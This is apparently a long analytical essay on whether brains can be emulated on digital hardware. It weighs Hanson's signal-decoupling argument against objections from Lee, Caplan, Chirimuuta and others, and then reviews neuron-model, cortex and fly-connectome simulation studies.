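1. Every known signal processor has vastly more degrees of freedom than its signals use. (A system's degrees of freedom are the independent quantities needed to describe its full physical state.)
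2. If the extra degrees of freedom could freely disturb the signals, the intended relation between input and output would break down.
3. A working signal processor must therefore keep its signals largely separate from the rest of its physics. This separation is called decoupling.
4. Natural selection shaped brains to process signals, so brains must decouple too.
5. To emulate a brain, it is enough to identify the quantities that carry its signals and the way each part turns inputs into outputs.

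Hanson allowed one rare exception, for devices that let in random disturbances because randomness helps with the task. He saw no reason to expect decoupling in weather, because weather has no intended outputs.

His evidence included artificial ears, which 200,000 people then had and which restore useful hearing without simulating the ear's tissues. He also pointed out that people can do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. His aim was a machine that could replace human workers, and he thought the equivalent of a mildly drugged brain would be good enough for that.

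Hanson expected the signals to use only "a tiny fraction" of the brain's degrees of freedom, but he admitted that nobody knew how many. Simulating even a tiny fraction could take more computation than is feasible. Describing the position and velocity of every atom in the example neuron takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ numbers. The ninth level in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which tracks where protein complexes are, stores about 10¹⁰ bytes per neuron. Even at one byte per number, that is one number for every 360,000 in the full description, but running such a model would take 10³⁰ FLOP/s by the roadmap's estimate. Decoupling could therefore be extensive without making premise 1 false at the level of detail that thinking needs.

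### Protein folding

In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee argued that nobody had made an artificial ear by scanning a natural one. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, so they could build a device that did the ear's job in a different way. Nobody understood the brain's job well enough to do the same. He added that computers, not brains, were the special case, because people had designed computers to be easy to reason about.

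After the weather, Lee turned to the example of protein folding. Biologists knew a protein's building blocks and much of the chemistry that folds it, but they still found its final shape very hard to calculate. Lee cited the belief that protein folding in general is NP-hard. He concluded that knowing a system's parts in detail does not necessarily provide an efficient way to predict the whole. He thought natural selection did not depend on whether a system was mathematically tractable, so the brain probably had at least some features that computers could not simulate efficiently.

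A reader called Peter objected in the comments that NP-hardness describes the hardest proteins, while an arbitrary protein might be much easier. Lee accepted the correction and said that for some real proteins the calculation might require an enormous amount of computation without being impossible. Programs trained on known structures can now predict the shapes of most natural proteins, so the example no longer supports his argument. His general point still holds, because knowing the rules for every neuron would not by itself provide a shortcut to predicting what 86 billion of them do together.

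In a brief answer added to his own post, Hanson wrote that he expected brain cells to have a simple description because they process signals, but did not expect one for protein folding, which, like the weather, is not designed to do so. He said researchers already had fairly good models of some cell types and only needed to do the same for the others.

Lee's remark about tractability does not address Hanson's argument, which does not require selection to have favoured brains that are easy to compute. If animals with reliable signals left more offspring, and signals are more reliable when they depend on fewer quantities, then brains became easier to emulate as a side effect. But this effect might be small, because even if a cell is far simpler to describe as a signal processor than as a collection of molecules, the simpler description might still contain thousands of chemical concentrations.

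The two men agreed more about AI than their exchange suggests. In another comment under his second post, Lee wrote that if strong AI ever arrived, it would come from understanding the brain at a high level and rebuilding its functions with conventional software. He was arguing against the plan to copy a brain without understanding it, and he never defended premise 3.

The physicist Richard Jones later restated Lee's objection in terms of molecules. According to Hanson's *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Jones argued that a brain has no "clean digital abstraction layer" because nobody designed one into it. Processing information physically changes a brain's synapses, and molecules cause those changes by changing shape. Jones therefore considered the molecule the basic unit of biological information processing.

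Hanson replied that evolution also produces modular designs, such as organs with separate jobs. Engineers already make chips that rewire themselves as they run. Jones's reasoning would also imply that nobody could replace any organ without modelling it molecule by molecule, since bones and muscles are made of molecules too. This reply refutes an argument based only on the brain being made of molecules, but it doesn't settle whether brain cells use more of their molecular detail than bones do.

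### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, thought Hanson had mistaken a metaphor for a fact. Data can be moved from one computer to another, but in Caplan's view the mind is a computer only metaphorically. Hanson replied in *Theories vs. Metaphors* that he meant it literally. According to what he called the standard theory, the main function of minds is to process signals, and the theory of signal processors implies that very different devices can perform the same function.

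Caplan (2012) replied that this was not a theory at all. He wrote that Hanson, in conversation, had used "signal processor" so broadly that even a rock counted, because a rock "processes" signals about other objects by warming, cooling or moving. If everything is a signal processor, calling the brain one doesn't help us determine whether anybody can upload it.

Hanson's published definition is narrower and excludes rocks, because nobody designed or selected them to maintain a relation between inputs and outputs. One of Caplan's readers, Lawrence D'Anna, added that signal processors need high input impedance and low output impedance, and rocks have neither. An amplifier with high input impedance draws very little current from the device that feeds it, so it barely disturbs the signal it receives. If its output impedance is also low, its output voltage stays nearly the same whatever device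 it feeds. An engineer can therefore predict what a chain of such amplifiers will do from a simple rule for each one.

Caplan's objection still leaves Hanson with something to prove. Decoupling does not follow from the broad definition, since a rock responds to almost everything that happens to it. It may follow from the narrow definition, but Hanson's case then depends on showing that brain cells are enough like amplifiers. A reader of his post gave two reasons for doubt: the brain does other things besides processing signals, and evolution can reach only designs that arise through small changes to existing animals. Selection might therefore make the brain a purer signal processor over time without making any part of it completely pure.

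### Medium independence

Philosophers debate a related question under the name of medium independence. A process is medium-independent if it can take place in many materials. A Morse message can consist of flashes, beeps or marks on paper, because only the pattern of long and short matters. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) explains that digestion is medium-dependent because it consists of particular chemical changes to particular substances.

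The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that computation is medium-independent and that the brain computes. Mazviita Chirimuuta and Rosa Cao have objected that signalling in the brain relies on chemistry, which depends on the shapes of specific molecules. Zoe Drayson defended medium independence against this objection in a 2025 paper. Chirimuuta replies to that paper in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026).

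According to Chirimuuta, Drayson says that critics have misunderstood the claim that computation is medium-independent. Drayson accepts that the physical properties of nerve tissue affect how it processes information, but holds that to compute is to implement a formal system, a set of abstract rules for manipulating symbols. Because these rules are not defined in terms of any material, a computation in nerve tissue is as medium-independent as one in electronics.

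Chirimuuta asks why we should think that the brain implements a formal system. Engineers designed digital computers to do this, but brains evolved without a design. She argues that people confuse two kinds of abstraction, and Williams draws the same distinction in *Two senses of medium independence*. The rules of chess are abstract because they are not physical things, while a street map is abstract because it leaves things out. Models of the brain are abstract in the same way as the map, so a model's usefulness does not show that the brain contains only what the model includes.

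Drayson can be right about what computation is without weakening the argument from simulation cost. Chirimuuta points out that even if the brain implements a formal system, running that system in another material might take "a data centre the size of Asia". Evidence that some neurotransmitters take part in computation would not settle how hard the brain is to simulate either. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* describes three ways to interpret such evidence: some mental operations are not computations, the brain does not perform the kind of computation that existing theories describe, or some computation is medium-dependent. Under any of the three, a digital computer can represent the concentration of a neurotransmitter as a number. The computing resources required depend on how many such numbers the model needs and how often the program must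 update them.

### Practical medium dependence

Chirimuuta therefore proposes a concept that includes cost. What a system does is practically medium-independent if it meets two conditions:

1. Some formal description of the system can feasibly be implemented in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that observers have found in the system.

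A system that fails either condition is practically medium-dependent. "Fundamentally different" means a difference such as that between living cells and silicon. "Feasibly" means within the laws of nature and the resources people can reasonably be expected to have, without relying on unrealistic future technology. For the brain, she counts only cognitive functions, so a copy would not have to maintain cell membranes.

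She thinks most ordinary computers pass, because engineers could build slower or less efficient versions from other materials. She expects quantum computers to fail, because no classical machine could match their speed.

For the brain, she argues, no single description meets both conditions. Artificial neural networks meet condition 1, since they run on ordinary chips, but they leave out the chemistry and reproduce only some of a brain's abilities. A description that included the molecular signals might meet condition 2, but then it would take too much computation to run. She admits that neuroscientists do not know how much detail a model can leave out, and she cites a greatly simplified model of part of the cortex that performed surprisingly well. Her reason for expecting such models to fall short comes from evolution:

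1. Nervous systems evolved under strict limits on energy and materials.
2. A piece of matter can carry the most information for its cost when as many of its physical properties as possible carry signals.
3. If a system's function can feasibly move to a fundamentally different material, most of the original material's details must be irrelevant to the function. Those details are unused capacity.
4. Natural selection could not have tolerated so much waste.
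5. The brain is therefore practically medium-dependent.

She illustrates the second step with an arm used for signalling. One arm carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and more if observers can also tell intermediate angles apart. With sixteen distinguishable angles, for example, it carries four bits, as many as four arms with two positions each. The richer code is harder to transfer to an object that does not bend like an arm.

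*The case against medium independence* (Chirimuuta, 2024) compares two ways people could send messages using the positions of sheep on a hillside. They could build paths with electric fences and assign a meaning to each position. The fences take materials and power, but any object that fits on the paths could replace the sheep. Alternatively, they could let the sheep roam and gradually learn to read the flock's natural movements. This takes much less material and power, but the code would change if goats replaced the sheep, because goats move differently. Chirimuuta thinks evolution works in the second way and that a digital computer resembles the fenced hillside. For instance, the computer's fans use energy to keep temperature from affecting the voltages that stand for 0 and 1.

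Chirimuuta concludes from the brain's practical medium dependence that human-like artificial general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware. She uses the term to mean a system that gains the whole integrated set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's supposed algorithms. She considers synthetic biology the only feasible path to human-like intelligence, although the technical difficulties make the attempt unrealistic for now.

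She allows that artificial neural networks may already have, or may later develop, "an alien form of information processing" that deserves to be called intelligence. She also leaves open how severe the obstacle is, and suggests estimating the computation needed to simulate both the chemical and electrical signals in a neural circuit. The estimate would show whether the simulation is only beyond today's energy supply or would need resources on a cosmic scale.

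### Thagard's energy argument

The philosopher Paul Thagard, whom Chirimuuta cites as a forerunner, made a related argument in 2022 against substrate independence, the idea that thinking does not depend on any particular kind of material. He reasoned that real-world information processing depends on energy, and that energy depends on the material. A neuron runs on glucose and a chip on electricity, and they differ greatly in how much information they process per joule. He concluded that information processing depends on the material too. Thagard acknowledged that the argument is not a strict proof, because A may depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C.

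Thagard used an argument about energy to challenge a thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same job. If each part behaves exactly as the neuron did, the whole brain should behave as before. He replied that real chips would be too large to fit, would work at different speeds from neurons and would need a different power supply.

These are serious problems for a surgeon, but a computer that emulates the whole brain at once avoids most of them because it does not have to fit inside a skull or run on glucose. Thagard shows that the choice of material changes how much energy a computation takes. To prove that it also changes which computations people can perform, he would need to show that another material requires more energy than they could supply. He claimed only that nobody should assume human thought will transfer to computers, not that AI is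 impossible.

### Complicated physics and simple functions

Chirimuuta argues that because the brain uses many physical properties, no feasible description captures what it does. This doesn't follow, because a circuit that evolved on a computer chip also uses many physical properties, yet a feasible description captures what it does.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used artificial evolution to configure a chip with changeable internal connections. A program generated many configurations, tested each on the physical chip and bred new ones from the best. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the task was to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. After thousands of generations, the chip could do this without a clock or external components.

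The winning circuit used an array of ten by ten cells. Some cells had no connecting path to the working part of the circuit, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. Circuits that evolve in this way may also depend on temperature and fail on another chip. Chirimuuta and Jones would predict this, because selection had made use of whatever physical properties the silicon had and had not kept the signals separate from the rest of the physics.

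Yet the circuit's function is simple to describe. In a hundredth of a second, a 1 kHz signal completes ten cycles and a 10 kHz signal completes a hundred. A program that counts the cycles and checks whether there are more than fifty does the same job on almost any computer. Simulating the stray electrical effects in the chip would take vastly more computation to get the same answer.

What a brain does is far harder than telling two tones apart, and nobody can describe it as briefly. The circuit shows only that a function can be simple to compute even when the device performing it uses its material in complicated ways. To find out whether the brain's function is simpler than its physics, researchers have to test models that omit some of the physical details.

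Weather and hunger move the roaming sheep whether or not they have anything to do with the message. A copy must include these influences where they carry information that the receiver uses, but otherwise they are noise and can be replaced with random numbers. Any real receiver can also distinguish only a limited number of positions, so a digital copy can round them off. The roaming flock may still need a more complicated model than the fenced one, but the model would not have to include every muscle in every sheep.

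The claim that an unused property is wasted capacity also has a gap. A molecule's orientation can carry a message only if something in the cell detects it before other processes scramble it. Detecting the message and protecting it both use resources, so the resources needed to signal with every available property could outweigh the benefit. Chirimuuta accepts that cells must control noise and prevent unwanted interference, but she does not estimate how much of their potential capacity this leaves. Replying to her earlier commentary, Neal Anderson and Piccinini wrote that a property can be useful without carrying information, for example by supporting the parts that do.

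The spike trades capacity for reliability. As it travels along a nerve fibre, the membrane keeps restoring it to full size, so small differences in its height mostly disappear on the way. Spikes use a lot of energy, and Chirimuuta notes that the brain relies on less energy-intensive chemical reactions for most local signalling. It uses spikes where signals must travel far and arrive on time. For long distances, selection favoured a signal that uses more energy but is fairly well insulated from its surroundings, much as Hanson would expect. His argument has less force inside a synapse, where molecules travel only a tiny distance.

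### Resistance to disturbance

Hanson treats the brain's tolerance of drugs and blows as evidence that its signals are decoupled from most of its physics, but a system can also withstand a disturbance by compensating for it. A house with a thermostat stays warm on a cold night because the heating responds to the cold. A model that left out the weather and the thermostat would get the house's fuel use wrong and could not predict what happens when the boiler fails. Similarly, a brain might work normally under a mild drug because its cells adjust to the drug, using the chemistry that a modeller hoped to leave out.

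How well the brain tolerates a disturbance also depends on the kind of disturbance. A tenth of a milligram of LSD can alter perception for hours, and general anaesthetics abolish consciousness without destroying any neurons. The brain is also more sensitive to temperature than a computer chip. People are usually unconscious once their core temperature falls to about 28 °C, nine degrees below normal, while many processors work from near freezing to almost 100 °C.

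Warm-blooded animals avoid the effects of this sensitivity by keeping their temperature steady, which takes much of the energy in their food. This weakens both arguments. The brain's signals are not decoupled from temperature in the way Hanson's theory suggests they might be. Keeping warm is also the same kind of energy use as running a computer's fans, which Chirimuuta presents as part of the energy needed for medium independence. A steady temperature benefits muscles and other organs too, so the brain may not be the main reason animals use this energy. Still, they evidently have enough energy to keep some physical conditions from disturbing their signals.

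The brain's tolerance for chemical variation limits how precise a model needs to be. If people think normally when the concentration of some chemical varies by 10%, a model can also be wrong about that concentration by 10%, provided its other parts respond correctly. The exact positions of molecules change trillions of times a second and never repeat, so ordinary thinking cannot depend on any one arrangement. This suggests that a simulation does not need to track every atom, but it may still need to track chemical concentrations in every part of every cell.

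In a passage on the Brain Preservation Foundation's website, Aaronson contrasts two possibilities. Either the brain has a clean layer of neurons, connections and synapse strengths that the molecules beneath it affect only as random noise, or microscopic details matter as well, perhaps even the exact quantum state of some sodium ions. Many of the levels in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lie between these extremes. For instance, spikes might be well separated from the chemistry over seconds, while learning over days depends on proteins inside the synapse.

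### The energy budgets of animals and engineers

The brain runs on 20 watts, so at least one material can support human thought with little energy. We cannot infer from this how much energy the same abilities would take in silicon. It could be ten times as much or 10²⁰ times as much, and premise 1 would be true only in the second case.

Chirimuuta argues that practically medium-independent designs use too much energy to have evolved. Such a design could still be feasible for engineers, because they can connect a machine to a power station, while an animal has to get its energy from food. A machine that used a million times as much power as a brain would draw 20 megawatts, which is far more than any animal could get from food but within reach of a large data centre.

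Evolution also had a narrower choice of materials than engineers do. *Is the mind a program?*, a 2024 forum post, argues that new biological mechanisms take over existing processes and so become entangled with them. Chirimuuta similarly says that cells reuse their metabolic pathways for signalling. This explains why brains consist of modified cells. No animal lineage could have used silicon instead, so the fact that evolution never produced a digital brain is weak evidence about how well one would work.

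According to the same post, neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate some features of neurons, can be 10,000 times more energy-efficient than ordinary processors, which gives a rough idea of how much extra energy general-purpose hardware needs. If the brain's advantage over silicon were that size, separating software from hardware would take much more energy but still be feasible. Chirimuuta expects the gap to be much larger because neuromorphic chips still leave out chemical signals. Her argument that the separation is infeasible therefore depends on how much computation it would take to simulate those signals, and she gives no figure for that.

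### What counts as matching a brain

Even a large penalty would apply only to machines that have to meet Chirimuuta's second condition, which requires a description to account for every observed cognitive capacity. The condition makes sense for her purpose because she wants to know whether something made of another material is functionally equivalent to a brain, and a model that reproduces only a few selected abilities is not.

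Brain-equivalent AI has a lower standard to meet in one respect, because it need not perform human tasks the way people do. A pocket calculator doesn't make the mistakes people make when carrying digits, or slow down as they do when tired. It would therefore fail as a model of human arithmetic, but it does arithmetic well enough that nobody would hire a person to do it instead. One of Chirimuuta's complaints about neural networks is that they learn at very different rates from animals. This is good evidence that they are not equivalent to brains, but it counts against brain-equivalent AI only if it prevents them from doing some task.

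Hanson's standard is lower still, since he asks only for machines that can replace workers in most of the economy. These machines could lack many human capacities, such as a sense of smell, if few jobs required them.

Chirimuuta's definition of human-like AGI also requires the machine to work by approximating the brain's own algorithms. Her argument supports premise 2, but for premise 3 she would have to show that no other algorithm could do the same tasks. She allows for "alien" intelligence, which leaves open the possibility that another algorithm could. A digital system might reason, plan and use language as well as any person without sharing the brain's methods or being conscious. Such a system would be brain-equivalent AI even if Chirimuuta is right about what evolution did with the brain's chemistry.

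## How much biological detail brain function needs

Researchers can investigate how many of the brain's physical details affect thinking by leaving a detail out of a model and checking whether the model still behaves like living tissue. Evolutionary theory alone cannot answer the question. The experiments so far cover single neurons, patches of mouse cortex and the nervous systems of small animals, so any conclusion about human reasoning is an extrapolation.

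### A deep network for one neuron

A neuron receives most of its input on its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. An integrate-and-fire model ignores the branches and adds up all the inputs at a single point. In a real neuron, inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered over several branches.

To find out how much the branches add, *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) used an existing simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the largest types of neuron in the cortex. The simulation copied the shape of a rat's neuron and included 12 ion channels in each compartment of the dendrites. The team sent random spikes through synapses all over its branches and recorded its response.

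They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the response from the same input. These networks consist of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a result. For every millisecond, a network had to predict whether the simulated cell would fire and the voltage at its cell body. The team measured how complicated the neuron's behaviour was by the size of the network needed for a good match.

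| Simulated neuron | Network that matched it | Spike score | Typical voltage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | one hidden unit | 0.997 | 1.23 millivolts |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | one hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 | 0.58 millivolts |
| Pyramidal cell with NMDA receptors | seven hidden layers of 128 units | 0.991 | 0.71 millivolts |

The spike score is the probability that the network gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

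The difference between one layer and seven comes from a single type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. It passes a substantial current only if a chemical signal has arrived and the voltage around the receptor is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds, which allows inputs to combine even when they arrive at different times. Four hidden units were enough to capture these effects on a single branch with nine synapses, taken from a simulated mouse neuron, but the seven-layer network had to model a whole tree of such branches.

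This is good evidence that a point neuron leaves out some of what a cortical neuron does, and that one kind of molecule can greatly change how a cell combines its inputs. But it is not evidence that an emulation must track molecules, because the simulated cell represents its NMDA receptors with a short formula that relates their current to time and voltage. A compartment model that includes this formula reproduces the effect without simulating how individual receptors change shape.

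The size of the network is only an upper bound on the neuron's complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that their training method might miss a much smaller network that does equally well, and they tried only two types of network. The number of layers also seems flexible. ELSC's *Paper of the Month* (2021), a summary of the version published that year, gives five to eight layers, but *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the networks performed almost as well with four. The bound also applies only to the simulated cell. A living neuron may do things that the simulation leaves out, and human neurons seem more complicated than rat neurons. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of the same size predicted a simulated human cell less accurately than a simulated rat cell.

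Even so, simulating a neuron this way takes far less computation than simulating it atom by atom. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers. If it uses each for one multiplication and one addition per simulated millisecond, it needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Giving one such network to each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or roughly 900 El Capitans. That is close to the corrected figure for level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. The estimate is probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs each.

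The match is also less exact than it looks from the spike scores. A cell that fires once per second is silent for 999 milliseconds out of every 1,000, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% in the silent milliseconds would add about one false spike for every real one. How much this matters depends on how well a brain tolerates stray spikes.

### Chemical signals and glia

The simulated pyramidal cell had no hormones, glia or blood supply. Rosa Cao thinks such omissions are serious. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), she argues that many kinds of brain activity besides the spike have crucial roles, and that evolution has thoroughly entangled the brain's information processing with its metabolism. A replacement part would have to do several of these jobs at once, and far fewer materials could do that than philosophers usually assume.

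Her examples include nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue and affects cells without passing through synapses. ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, also acts as a signal between cells. Some of this ATP comes from astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells that help regulate synapses. In fruit flies, experimenters have found that astrocytes directly control startle responses and movement guided by chemicals.

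Cao also questions the thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time with chips. She suggests counting a neuron's internal changes among its outputs, because they alter how it responds later. A chip that reproduced only the neuron's current spiking behavior would behave more and more differently from the original, because the neuron would have kept learning.

These examples are strong evidence against any model that contains only spikes and fixed connections, but much weaker evidence that an adequate model is out of reach. A chemical's concentration evens out as it spreads through tissue, so a program can often track it on a coarse grid. A grid of cubes ten micrometres wide would divide a human brain into about 1.3 × 10¹² pieces. With 10 operations per cube per update and 1,000 updates per second, tracking one chemical takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and tracking a hundred takes about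 10¹⁸, which El Capitan could supply. Chemistry inside individual synapses needs a much finer grid. The roadmap's estimate for level 6 is as high as 10²⁵ FLOP/s because a model at that level calculates concentrations in every compartment of every neuron.

Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a great deal of computation, and argues that differences of enough orders of magnitude could make some simulations impossible in the time and space available. This argument would be decisive if an emulation had to follow the proteins' atoms. But biochemists usually predict a reaction's speed from the chemicals' concentrations and a measured rate, and when only a few molecules are present, a program can use random numbers to decide when each reaction happens. The greater difficulty is that nobody has measured most of these rates in living human neurons.

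Her doubts apply mainly to the full collection of states and processes in a brain living its normal life. She describes herself as "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, where fewer of the brain's properties matter.

### The effect of one extra spike

The strongest evidence against the need for an exact simulation comes from slightly disturbing a living brain. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports recordings from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from its whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. Each connection can be weak, since a neuron with 1,500 targets, for instance, only needs to give each of them about a 2% chance of firing once more.

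If every extra spike caused another 28, there would be over 600,000 after four rounds. Inhibitory neurons keep total activity from exploding this way, but the detailed pattern of spikes soon differs from what it would have been without the first extra spike. The team calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, unrelated to what the animal senses. A single input from another cortical cell often changes the voltage by only about one millivolt.

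London and colleagues saw two ways the cortex could compute reliably despite so much noise. It could use a rate code, which carries information in the number of spikes neurons fire over a period, not in their exact timing. Or many neurons could fire together, producing voltage jumps large enough to stand out from the noise. The team found very few such jumps in their recordings and concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code.

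Even if they were wrong about the code, the amplification is experimental support for the view that ordinary thinking cannot depend on an exact microscopic state, because the brain never repeats one. A synapse releases its chemical signal partly at random, and one extra or missing release can determine whether a cell fires. An emulation can use random numbers with the right statistics for these events.

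Other evidence suggests that the timing of spikes sometimes matters. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice feeling an object with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes in the cells they studied came in periods of a few milliseconds after a touch. The number of spikes per touch also varied less than random firing would predict, often as little as is mathematically possible.

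A simulation offers one way to reconcile the two results. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) used a detailed model of rat cortex from the Blue Brain Project. Random neurotransmitter release at the synapses made the model chaotic, so two runs from the same starting point rapidly diverged. But weak signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory information to the cortex, could briefly overcome the chaos and make neurons fire at reliable times. Even if brain function depends on millisecond timing, a coarse model can represent it, since integrate-and-fire programs usually calculate spikes to a tenth of a millisecond.

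Some networks also tolerate timing errors with little loss of accuracy. In *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, a very small amount of noise noticeably shifted a simulated network's spike times but barely affected the accuracy of its output. Thirty times as much noise changed the whole pattern of activity but increased output errors only modestly.

Noise of this kind can average out over many cells, but a mistake in the model's rules cannot if it affects every neuron, as it would if all NMDA receptors closed too early. The brain's tolerance of random spikes is therefore a reason to leave exact microscopic states out of a simulation, but not receptors.

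### One rhythm from many different circuits

Some of the best evidence about how accurate the rules must be comes from the lobster's stomach. A small group of neurons there produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three sets of cells fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. Biologists know how the cells are connected and can easily tell whether the rhythm is normal.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified version with three model neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. In 4,047,375 of these circuits, about 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The team then compared those circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measures such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A total of 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all those simulated, fell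 within the lobsters' normal range on every measure.

The successful circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce the normal rhythm. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum tested, which was strong enough to keep the receiving cell's voltage nearly constant. The seventh, from one follower cell to another, was weak in nearly every successful circuit and is also weak in real lobsters.

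*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) later reported a similar result with a different type of model. Its circuits had closely matched rhythms, but seven of their 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of the allowed range. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues doubt that living circuits vary as much as simulated ones. In *Models wagging the dog*, they challenged Prinz's conclusion using their own experiments and models.

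The result means that an emulation may not need precise values for many of its parameters. The values still have to work together, since almost 98% of the combinations failed. Some parameters also matter more than others. According to *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), the pyloric rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the ion channels within the neurons.

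Prinz and her colleagues gave each model neuron eight types of membrane current. They varied the strengths of these currents but didn't replace them with something simpler. Their work reduces the precision a model needs, but it doesn't show that a model can leave out ion channels or represent fewer mechanisms.

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how disturbances can expose differences between circuits that seemed identical. For example, injecting current into one neuron can shift the rhythm by an amount that depends on the strength of its connections. This is a serious problem for copying a particular animal, because a copy might match its normal behaviour but react differently to a fever or a drug. These differences matter much less for building a machine with the same abilities, since any of the 452,516 circuits would work.

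### Detailed and simplified models of mouse visual cortex

The most direct way to test how much biological detail matters is to build two models with the same wiring, one with detailed neurons and one with simple ones, and compare both with a living brain. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* (Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues, 2018) did this for the layer of a mouse's visual cortex that receives most of the signals from the eyes.

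Their detailed model had 45,000 neurons. The central 10,000 had realistic shapes, with roughly 90 to 260 compartments each. The other 35,000 were integrate-and-fire neurons surrounding them to prevent artificial edge effects. The team adjusted the connection strengths using just two half-second trials, one with a moving striped pattern and one with a grey screen. They then tested the model on other patterns, photographs, film clips and flashes, and compared its responses with recordings from mice.

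The detailed model did well on many measures. Its excitatory neurons preferred lines at particular angles about as strongly as real ones, and its activity had a rhythm of around 20 cycles per second, as in mice. It almost completely failed to reproduce direction selectivity, the tendency of a cell to respond more to movement one way than the other. The team blamed this on the model's simplified input from the thalamus rather than on its neurons.

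They then replaced all the detailed neurons with integrate-and-fire neurons, keeping the same connections. One version had synapses that acted instantly, and the other had synapses whose effects faded over time. Both reproduced the main trends, but less accurately:

- In living mice, about 36% of the excitatory current in these neurons comes from the thalamus when they see their preferred pattern. The figure was 41% in the detailed model, 53% with instant synapses and 68% with fading ones.
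- The rhythm at 20 cycles per second largely disappeared with instant synapses. With fading synapses, the model produced a rhythm of 10 to 20 cycles per second.
- At least three-quarters of the simple neurons never fired without a visual stimulus, compared with half or fewer in the detailed model.

In the second result, giving each synapse a fading current restored much of the rhythm without restoring the neurons' shapes, which is why simple substitutes are worth looking for. Arkhipov and colleagues also say that better tuning might have improved the simple models further, so the remaining errors do not prove that simple neurons are inadequate.

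The wiring affected the neurons' preference for particular angles more than the type of neuron did. In the standard models, excitatory cells that preferred similar angles had more and stronger connections with each other. When the team assigned the connections and their strengths at random, both detailed and simple neurons largely lost their preference. Someone with a limited budget might therefore gain more from a better wiring diagram than from more detailed neurons.

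The 2020 model of mouse visual cortex mentioned earlier, by Yazan Billeh and colleagues, comes in two versions whose costs can be compared. The neurons at the centre of one version have many compartments, while every neuron in the other is a point that follows a slightly extended integrate-and-fire rule. The Allen Institute's *About the model* describes the two versions as having exactly the same connections, and *Brain Modeling ToolKit* reports that both produced firing rates and direction selectivity similar to those in experiments.

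| Version of the 2020 model | Processor cores | Time per simulated second | Core-minutes per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central neurons with many compartments | 384 | slightly over 1 hour | about 23,000 |
| Point neurons only | 1 | about 3 minutes | about 3 |

The detailed version takes nearly 8,000 times as much computation and improves these measures modestly at best. The simple version can also do more than imitate recordings. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* (2022) describes a network of 51,978 simple neurons, based on Billeh's data, that learned to perform several visual tasks.

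These comparisons are limited, however, because the detailed neurons in the 2018 model had voltage-sensitive channels only at the cell body. Adding them to the dendrites would have taken too much computation. The model therefore could not show whether the complicated dendritic effects that Beniaguev's team found matter for vision. It also could not be used to test learning, because it covered only a few seconds at a time and its synapses never changed.

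### Fly brains built from wiring diagrams

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse's brain, so both cortex models rely on guesses about which cells connect. Researchers have mapped nearly every connection in an adult fruit fly's brain, so there they can test simple model neurons without errors from guessed wiring.

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulates a fruit fly brain from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron follows the same integrate-and-fire equation with the same settings. The neurons differ only in their connections and in the neurotransmitter they release, which determines whether they excite or inhibit their targets.

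The team activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar or water and noted which other cells became active. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to these tastes in living flies and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which cells would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and the team confirmed this by activating the cells with light. Stimulating the model's antennal touch sensors activated the circuit that real flies use to clean their antennae. Of the 164 predictions the team compared with experiments, 91% were correct.

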